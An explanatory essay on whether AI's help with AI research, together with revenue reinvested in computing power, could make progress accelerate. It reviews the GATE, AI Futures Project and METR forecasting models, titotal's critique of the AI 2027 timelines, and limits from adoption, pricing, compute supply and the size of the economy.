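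When AI speeds up coding, research speeds up by less, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. Work that took 100 hours now takes 60 + 5 = 65 hours, so the researcher gets about 1.5 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be less than 1.7 times. OpenAI similarly says of its own data that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and hold back progress. Its researchers also ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had much more computing power by then, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

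Neither company's figures give the elasticity that the condition requires. To estimate it, a researcher would need to know how much more progress a laboratory makes when its models improve by a known amount but its staff and computing power stay the same. The published figures measure activity and task success during months when all three were changing.

Other evidence comes closer to measuring the value of AI's work. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is within the range of METR's survey and well below Anthropic's fourfold figure. OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' research judgement. Those interviewed credited people with the ideas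 behind GPT-6 Astra that were examined, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a project with those of its own researchers. Claude's choice was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

To test how far extra spending on AI research effort can go, METR set an agent to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Contributors told METR that each 1 per cent improvement takes about $2,500 of human labour. The agent found its first improvements for much less, but its progress had nearly stopped by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars, whereas human work continued to yield improvements for longer. This result comes from one run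 on one task. If it holds more widely, laboratories will strengthen the feedback loop more by building agents that can find the harder improvements than by running more agents.

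## How do simulation models of AI progress represent the feedback, and what do they predict?

The elasticity condition can show whether growth will keep accelerating, but it gives no dates, so researchers build simulations to estimate them. A simulation takes today's values, calculates how much progress they produce over a short period, updates the values and repeats. Most of the inputs are uncertain, so modellers usually run the simulation many times, picking the inputs at random from plausible ranges, and report the median result.

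Three recent models build on Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023. Davidson estimated how much effective compute (training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) AI would need to do every task in AI research, and how much less it would need to do a fifth of them. Between those two points, AI gradually takes over the research and speeds up its own progress. With Davidson's settings, AI that can do almost everything people can do arrives in 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and that correcting for this, with no change to the feedback, brings the date forward by about a decade, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

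### GATE: from investment to automation and back

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole world economy as a loop in which investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and output pays for more investment. Effective compute here includes the computing power that runs finished models as well as the power that trains them. As long as physical limits are far away, it changes each year by

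E′ = (S′/S) E − δE + I H S

where E is effective compute, S is algorithmic efficiency, δ is the share of hardware lost each year (about 30 per cent), I is investment in new hardware and H is the computing power that a dollar buys. Better algorithms make every existing chip more useful, so they multiply all of E. Better chips help only with new purchases. Spending on research raises both S and H, following equations like the Jones model but with a ceiling on each.

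Effective compute then determines what share of tasks AI can do. Above a starting threshold, each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points. If AI can do 10 per cent of tasks at the threshold and needs a million times as much effective compute to do them all, each tenfold increase adds 15 points. Within limits, a company can make up for a smaller training run by running the AI for longer on each task.

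The tasks complement each other, so those that AI can't yet do hold back output. In the extreme case, production needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI does a share f of the tasks and the displaced workers all move to the remaining ones, the economy can produce 1/(1 − f) times as much, so automating 90 per cent of tasks allows ten times the output. If the displaced workers can't move, automation doesn't increase output.

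An imaginary planner completes the feedback loop by dividing output between consumption and investment to give people the most benefit from consumption over time. Growth in computing power is therefore a result of the model. The planner can draw on the income of the whole economy, rather than on AI companies' sales, and in the basic version knows exactly how AI will develop. Investors without that foresight would probably spend less, and *GATE* has an optional extension for such uncertainty.

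GATE represents AI's help with AI research only indirectly. In the model, progress in algorithms depends on research spending, whether on people or on AI systems, so automation speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer. With its median settings, GATE predicts that AI will first be able to do almost everything in 2034, according to AI Futures Project.

### The AI Futures Model: coding first, then judgement

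The AI Futures Model leaves out the wider economy and follows research inside one leading AI company. Its core is

E = C × S

S′ = research effort × S^(1 − β)

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

where C is training compute and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, so that 1 − β plays the part of s in the Jones model. Experiment throughput is how much experimental work the company gets done, which depends on both coding labour and computing power. Research taste is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them.

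The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. The original method for predicting when this will happen extends the trend in time horizons until they reach a level the forecaster thinks is long enough, adjusting for changes in computing power, staff and help from AI itself. The second stage ends when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

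Faster coding gradually helps less, because programmers who can set up experiments instantly still have to wait for computers to run them. Better taste in choosing experiments gets more progress out of the same computers, so the model can produce runaway growth from taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

If only taste improved, each doubling of AI's speedup of research would take 20 per cent longer than the last in the median case. But in 38 per cent of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17 per cent each takes at most about 70 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take 26 years in the median case and just over three years at the 70 per cent rate.

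Growth in computing power shortens these times, so fast progress is possible even without runaway growth from taste. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best people at virtually all mental work. With parameters from Eli Lifland, one of its builders, the model gives a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year and a 43 per cent chance that it does so within three. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

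### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, cuts them to eight. Kwa published it in February 2026 after finding the larger model hard to understand and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. It comes down to two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1 − β)

f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)^v

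Here L is human research labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and E₅₀ is the effective compute at which it can do half of them. The exponents α and ζ are the elasticities of research output with respect to labour and compute. The second equation has the same form as the Fisher–Pry model, with effective compute in place of time.

As in the extreme case of GATE, people do only the tasks that AI can't, so automating a share f of tasks multiplies labour by 1/(1 − f). But research also needs computing power, so with α at 0.21, the middle of METR's range, automating 99 per cent of tasks multiplies labour by 100 and research output by only 2.6. METR was also cautious in assuming that AI never automates every task and in giving research taste no separate role.

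METR assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026 and that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Human labour doubles every year until 2029, then grows by 10 per cent a year. On these assumptions, the median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

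Feedback contributes surprisingly little to that date. In the terms of the elasticity condition, the total strength of the loops is at most 1 − β + αv, and the highest value that METR's ranges allow is about 0.93. Algorithmic progress in this model therefore can't keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs. With each parameter in the middle of its range, solving the equations step by step gives the following dates:

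| Change to the model | 99% of AI research automated |
|---|---|
| None | Around the end of 2032 |
| AI's boost to labour stays at its January 2026 level | Autumn 2033 |
| Compute grows fourfold a year until 2029, not 2.6-fold | Spring 2031 |
| Compute stays at its January 2026 level | Not this century |

Turning off the feedback delays the date by less than a year, while plausible changes in compute growth shift it by more. In METR's sensitivity analysis, β and v matter most, but METR specifies only one path for compute.

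### Which loops do the models close?

| Model | Does AI help AI research? | Do economic gains pay for compute? | Growth in compute | Main inputs from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Only indirectly, through a richer economy | Yes, from the output of the whole economy | Produced by the model | Population growth, compute needed for full automation, physical limits |
| AI Futures Project's model | Yes, through coding and research taste | No | Assumed | Human labour, requirements for an Automated Coder |
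| METR's simpler model | Yes, through the share of tasks automated | No | Assumed | Human labour, compute needed to automate half of research |

None of the three models represents AI companies buying computing power with their revenue. The two models built to forecast AI research leave out the economic loop. GATE includes one but uses a planner in place of companies and investors.

An assumed path for compute can quickly become outdated. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, who works on the AI Futures Model, noted that nobody had updated its inputs since December and that he now expected more spending on data centres than he had then. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had risen about sevenfold. A model with a revenue loop would have raised its forecast of compute automatically, though it could have overreacted if the surge proved temporary.

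### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Model replaced the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. The simpler version of that earlier model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success, which would double in 4.5 months. It then extended the trend until AI became a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. In some simulations the doubling time stayed constant. In others, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, so that the total time for endless doublings was

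4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach other levels, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Required time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 42 months | 28 months |
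| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed criticism of the model, objecting mainly to this curve. It reaches infinity on the same date even if the starting time horizon is one second. The date also depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, and at 5 per cent it would be 90 months away instead of 45. Yet the original model treated 10 per cent as certain, and titotal thought the choice was poorly justified.

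Titotal also argued that there was too little data to support such a complex model. METR's chart then had only 11 points, and titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a few months. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than the 3 to 30 per cent that one of the model's authors believed.

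A second version of the model was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems. Titotal found that the code instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several of these points. The poor results for past years came largely from a bug in how the code calculated AI's speedup of research, and fixing it made the median date nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus some smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

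AI Futures Project defends the accelerating curve and now thinks the curve deserved more than the 45 per cent weight it had. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if AI can reach that level with a finite amount of effective compute, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. It also argues that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

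The first argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't show when the acceleration would begin or how fast it would be. A time horizon could double at a steady rate until it reached a year, and only then start doubling faster. So the argument supports including some accelerating curves, but the 10 per cent figure is still a guess.

### How the forecasts have moved

The new model of December 2025 pushed back the date for a superhuman coder by three to five years. With median parameters, the old model had given January 2027 if time horizons accelerated and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new one gave December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows:

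| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as an input to research | 1 year |

The old model, shown in the first row, contains a serious mistake about feedback. In it, a permanent doubling of research speed permanently doubled the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. This is equivalent to setting s to exactly 1 in the Jones model, so any help from AI would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The builders had not realised they were assuming this. They say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

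In early 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier, this time because of new evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because they shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new estimate of one doubling every four months.

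The August 2026 update moved the dates only slightly earlier but changed the methods considerably. It also lowered the predicted probability of very fast progress after the Automated Coder, because the model now allows for the time it takes to train a new system before a better algorithm has any effect. The dates now assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it down.

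In November, the researchers estimated that AI was speeding up progress much more than in even their most aggressive forecast from the August version. The 2025 model had too much feedback before coding was automated, and its successor had too little if the November estimate is right.

### Dating automation from coding speed and revenue

The time-horizon method requires guessing how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and perhaps no finite length would be enough. In August, AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

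The simplest form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other values that the update mentions, or that seem plausible, give quite different dates:

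| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Date when uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |

The estimate of the doubling time relies largely on two surveys at Anthropic, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If staff overstated uplift by the same factor in both surveys, the estimate would not change. But the first figure is a median for people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from comparing different groups and averages.

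METR's date is so much later partly because of how its model works. In the model, uplift minus one equals f/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks automated. This quantity also grows exponentially if effective compute does, but with each parameter in the middle of its range, it doubles about every nine months at first. The milestones also differ, since automating 99 per cent of tasks means an uplift of 100. METR's equations reach an uplift of 20, or 95 per cent automation, in the first half of 2030. That is still about two years after Kokotajlo's date, though METR's figure covers all AI research and not just coding.

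The revenue method starts from the past relationship between the leading AI company's run-rate revenue, R, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points:

R = R₀ × 10^((ECI − ECI₀)/15)

where R₀ and ECI₀ are today's values. The forecaster guesses how much revenue the leading company will have when it first develops an Automated Coder. The equation turns that into an ECI score, and the rest of the model gives the date when AI will reach it.

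Suppose we guess that the required revenue is $1 trillion a year. Starting from $65 billion and an ECI of 161, the company would need about 18 more points, which would take 14 months at the current 15 points a year. Raising the guess tenfold, to $10 trillion, would add only another year. AI Futures Project expects slower revenue growth than this calculation implies, with a median of five to seven times a year. At sixfold growth, revenue would reach $1 trillion in 18 months and $10 trillion in 34 months.

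Because revenue depends on capability rather than on the date, the forecast changes if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. But the equation attributes all past revenue growth to capability, including growth from more people using existing models. If AI stopped improving, forecast revenue would immediately stop growing, even though existing models would probably continue to gain users. AI Futures Project also warns that the equation leaves out profit margins and the share of computing power that serves customers.

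The method also leaves out the revenue feedback loop, in which companies spend what they earn on more computing power. It uses revenue only to estimate how close AI is to automating coding.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods and used the same assumptions about future computing power in each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

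### Which of titotal's criticisms still apply?

The newer model fixes the bug and accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but its time-horizon method still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. METR found that changing one parameter, which controls how much easier or harder successive doublings become, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo assumed exponential growth and changed nothing else, his forecast moved five years later, to 2034, although a doubling time of four months brought it forward to 2030. The uplift and revenue methods reduce this problem because neither requires an assumption about what happens as time horizons approach infinity.

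Both models still lack data. AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameters have empirical support and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's model has fewer parameters to guess, but Kwa calls its inputs "basically educated guesses" from other models and from asking around. The two models roughly agree, which shows that simplifying the model doesn't change the forecast much. Their agreement adds little independent evidence, since one is based on the other.

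Titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on models like these and should make plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty. Lifland agrees about the plans but thinks that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. For example, someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is betting on what AI will be able to do by the time they graduate, even if they never make an explicit forecast. Both positions are reasonable, and the history of revisions supports using a wide range of dates. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance of one after 2085.

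Titotal's demand that models be tested against past data is the hardest to meet. Kwa wanted to backtest METR's model on the years before 2026 but judged that this probably wasn't feasible, because AI did very little of the research before 2025. Researchers can use past data to test the models' assumptions about computing power and algorithms, but the data contain almost no examples of the feedback the models were built to represent.

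## What could slow or break the feedback?

The simulations contain few past examples of strong feedback, so a forecaster also has to ask where a loop could fail. The commercial loop has four links: better models lead to more use, use brings in revenue, revenue buys computing power, and computing power produces better models. The elasticities along a loop multiply, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. If all four links have an elasticity of 0.9, the product is 0.66. If one of them drops to 0.3, the product drops to 0.22.

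### From better models to more use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that organisations adopt AI slowly however capable the models are. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own limit on speed: inventing a method, turning it into products, early adoption, and changing organisations, laws and habits to suit the technology.

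Products lag behind methods because a model that does well on tests may be unreliable at work. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, quotes their example of a tool for predicting sepsis, which seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Once a reliable product exists, people still have to learn to use it, and firms may have to reorganise around it, as factories did for electricity. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades.

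AI may also speed up a step that causes little of the delay. Suppose an engineer takes two weeks to prepare a permit application and a regulator takes ten to approve it. If AI cuts the preparation to a day, the permit still takes more than ten weeks. A better model can't shorten the regulator's review, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor think even self-improving AI would not remove these barriers.

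Narayanan thinks that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn from use. Self-driving cars took two decades partly because each improvement depended on more driving on real roads. If other uses are similar, slow adoption will slow improvement by limiting data as well as revenue.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that high adoption figures for AI count access, not how much people use it or for what. One such figure is Stanford University's finding, cited in International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026), that 88 per cent of organisations used AI in 2025. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1 per cent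 of its users used them on a given day.

That last example also shows how quickly a barrier can fall. Use of thinking models rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. *Lab vs. Life* objects more broadly that AI may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs, and that firms that adopt it early may outcompete cautious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules and legal liability to limit this.

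Spending is a better test than user numbers, because business customers mostly pay for what they use. By September 2026, more than 1,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $1 million over a year, and about 250 had brought at least $10 million. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that weekly volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many companies' models, rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies meter use. Some of that growth came from OpenRouter gaining customers. The number of tasks surely grew by less than the number of tokens, because agents use many tokens per task.

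But half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by purpose go to programming and another fifth to technology. Use can be heavy in a few fields while change is slow elsewhere. In November 2026 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel still described people as adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

The evidence therefore counts against slow adoption in software but has little bearing on hospitals or courts. The sales loop can run on programming alone for a while, since it requires spending, not a transformed economy. Once most programmers have adopted AI, further growth will depend on fields where the barriers Narayanan and Kapoor describe are higher. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

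### From use to revenue

More use brings in more revenue only if prices don't fall too fast. Suppose a company sells 100 units at $1 each. If it halves the price and sells 180, revenue falls from $100 to $90. It would have to sell more than 200 units for revenue to grow.

The table extends this to different price elasticities (without the minus sign). Ten halvings cut a price about a thousandfold.

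| Price elasticity of use | Use after one halving | Revenue after one halving | Revenue after ten halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.87× | 0.93× | 0.5× |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 1× |
| 1.1 | 2.14× | 1.07× | 2× |
| 1.5 | 2.83× | 1.41× | 32× |

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate a short-run price elasticity of demand just above 1. They compared daily changes in the prices different providers charged for the same model, so their estimate includes customers who only switched providers. Total use probably responds less in the short run, but it could respond much more once firms have had time to build new products. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds demand inelastic overall, with some evidence that very cheap models led people to use AI for far more tasks.

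The price of matching the best models of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, yet Demirer and colleagues find that the average price paid per token has hardly changed. Customers have kept moving to better, more expensive models, so revenue has depended more on improvement than on price cuts. If models stopped improving, rivals would catch up and prices would probably keep falling, but customers would have no better model to move to. Wider adoption would raise revenue only if use grew faster than prices fell.

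Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. They cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores but account for under 30 per cent of tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025) find that closed models have about 80 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter at six times the price, so they receive about 96 per cent of spending (80 × 6 = 480, against 20 × 1 = 20 for open-weight models). If closed models had to match open-weight prices, total spending would fall by four-fifths at current use, and use would have to rise fivefold to offset the fall. OpenRouter handles under 1 per cent of the market, and its customers can switch models unusually easily, so the closed share may be higher elsewhere.

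*State of AI* attributes the premium to quality and trust, especially for important work. But many uses don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues find that weaker models dominate translation and role-play, so a better top model earns little there. As open-weight models improve, they will become good enough for more tasks.

Competition has already increased. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to a change from about two equal-sized competitors to about five. Du also finds that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main force behind falling prices. Cheap models may speed up adoption but leave their developers with less money for the next model. A forecaster who tracks only use would miss that break in the feedback.

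### From revenue to computing power

Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion, or 60 per cent of its revenue, on computing power for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026). But money can't buy capacity that hasn't been built, and *The world can't keep up with AI labs* describes demand for computing power as growing faster than anyone can add capacity.

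Companies wait a long time for computing capacity even after they sign a contract. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which the owner will deliver during 2027 and 2028. Each new site needs chips, a power supply and builders, and the scarcest of these determines how quickly it can be finished. Local opposition can stop a project that has all three, for instance if residents fear higher electricity bills or heavy water use. Cunningham and colleagues add that the supply of capital and the growth of the wider economy may limit growth in computing power.

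Shortages weaken the loop because part of any extra revenue goes on higher prices instead of more chips. In the earlier example, where 10 per cent more revenue bought 10 per cent more computing power and data, the economic loops contributed 0.36 to a total of 1.03. If the extra revenue buys only 5 per cent more, the loops contribute 0.18 and the total drops to 0.85, well below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

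Customers and researchers also compete for the same computers. Anthropic's agents use more computing power than its other products, so a surge in sales may leave less for research until new capacity arrives.

### Spending ahead of demand

Companies try to avoid such shortages by ordering capacity years in advance. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The total includes leases that have not yet begun.

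| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $449.3 billion | About $30 billion |

The first year's commitments equal 87 per cent of Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion. Revenue would have to be about 45 per cent above that run rate to cover the average yearly commitments from late 2027 to 2030, before staff and other costs. Anthropic could cover them with far slower revenue growth than in 2025, but not if revenue stagnated for long.

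While demand is growing, ordering capacity early strengthens the loop. The capacity arrives before the revenue that will pay for it, so the company can serve new customers and train its next model sooner. Long contracts also help suppliers borrow to build. The risk is that the company owes the same payments even if demand is lower than expected. Some of Anthropic's agreements require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

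Suppose two companies each expect revenue of $200 billion next year. One has committed to pay $120 billion for computing power. The other adjusts its purchases so that it always spends 60 per cent of its revenue on computing power.

| Actual revenue | Left after a fixed $120 billion | Left after spending 60% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $240 billion | $120 billion | $96 billion |
| $200 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
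| $160 billion | $40 billion | $64 billion |
| $120 billion | Nothing | $48 billion |
| $80 billion | −$40 billion | $32 billion |

If revenue is 20 per cent above plan, the committed company has 50 per cent more to reinvest, provided it has enough capacity to serve the extra demand. If revenue is 20 per cent below plan, it has 50 per cent less and may have to cut research, which delays the next model and slows revenue growth further.

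Anthropic has some protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, enough to cover the first year's commitments almost twice. Some of the commitments are also not fully binding. Cape Fear Advisors notes that either side can cancel a $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, although Anthropic could therefore lose the capacity when it needs it. A company in trouble could perhaps resell computing power to a rival, but not if demand fell across the whole industry, as the owners of unused fibre found after the telecoms boom.

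Losses could then spread to other companies. A separate company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, so lenders are relying largely on Broadcom's credit, as Forkast points out. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. A funding announcement from GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, and Amazon, which sells Anthropic computing power. If expectations fell, Anthropic could lose funding at the same time as its suppliers lost orders.

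Those expectations are high. PitchBook (2026) estimates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40 to 50 per cent. From October's run rate, revenue would have to grow by roughly 50 to 60 per cent a year. AI companies have recently grown faster than that, but base rates suggest that very few companies sustain such growth. PitchBook also calculates that a gross margin below 35 per cent would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70 to 81 per cent. A price war could therefore reduce investment even while use kept growing.

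Investors may be hard to reassure if the wider economic gains stay small. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Stanford study's judgement that AI "is not yet paying its way". The study also attributes more than 15 per cent of the gains in American shares in 2025 to Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 did not set off a reversal, but the slowdown was too brief to be much of a test.

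### From computing power to better models

Each equal gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires multiplying training computation by the same factor, so adding computing power brings diminishing returns. If a company's computing budget grows by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage, its gains will keep slowing unless its algorithms improve faster.

Training data may run short too. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that a lack of good data could hold back capabilities, and other research suggesting that most algorithmic progress comes from getting more out of the same data, which would make a shortage matter much less. The effect probably differs between fields. A computer can keep generating and checking new programming exercises, but finding out whether a business plan works means waiting for the results.

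AI research also needs experiments. If AI supplies unlimited research labour but computing power for experiments stays fixed, progress depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of computing power to labour when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power. They write research effort as

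F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where K is computing power for research, L is labour and γ sets the weight on computing power. The table gives both inputs equal weight and holds computing power fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 10× the labour | With 100× the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | Unlimited |
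| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

When σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power, for example because better-designed experiments need fewer runs. When σ is below 1, extra labour soon adds almost nothing. Better software alone could then make growth accelerate only if s, the elasticity of improvement with respect to the level already reached, were above 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a value fairly implausible.

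To estimate σ, they used 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing power and staff between 2014 and 2024 as computing got cheaper relative to wages. With raw computing power as the input, σ came out at 2.58, so computing power and staff are good substitutes. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and such tests get more expensive as models grow. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that staff can't replace experiments at all.

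Both estimates have serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input the second version is meant to study. The first version avoids this problem, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the result so much. The study shows that the answer depends on what researchers need computing power for, but it doesn't establish which version is right.

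Later theory hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers but explicitly leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

If labour and experiments turn out to be poor substitutes for each other, the links of the commercial loop matter more, because AI research could then keep speeding up only as fast as companies added computing power, which would depend on revenue, investors and construction. If they are good substitutes, progress could continue for some time after spending stalled.

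### How long could revenue keep tripling?

Even if every link held, the size of the economy would eventually limit revenue. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the world economy. That ratio is the basis of You and Bye's estimate that tripling every year would close the gap in about six years. The number of years, n, satisfies

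3ⁿ = 1,000, so n = ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3

Revenue would be $900 billion after two years, $8.1 trillion after four and $73 trillion after six. If the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year, revenue would take only about two months longer to match it.

This limits how long revenue can keep tripling in anything like today's economy, and the limit would matter well before the sixth year. In the fourth year alone, revenue would rise by $5.4 trillion, whereas a $100 trillion economy growing by 3 per cent adds $3 trillion. Unless the economy grew much faster, customers would have to make huge cuts to their other spending.

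World GDP isn't an exact ceiling on revenue. GDP counts only the value each firm adds, while revenue also includes sales to other firms, so the total revenue of all firms is well above GDP. But revenue would reach a ceiling twice as high less than eight months later.

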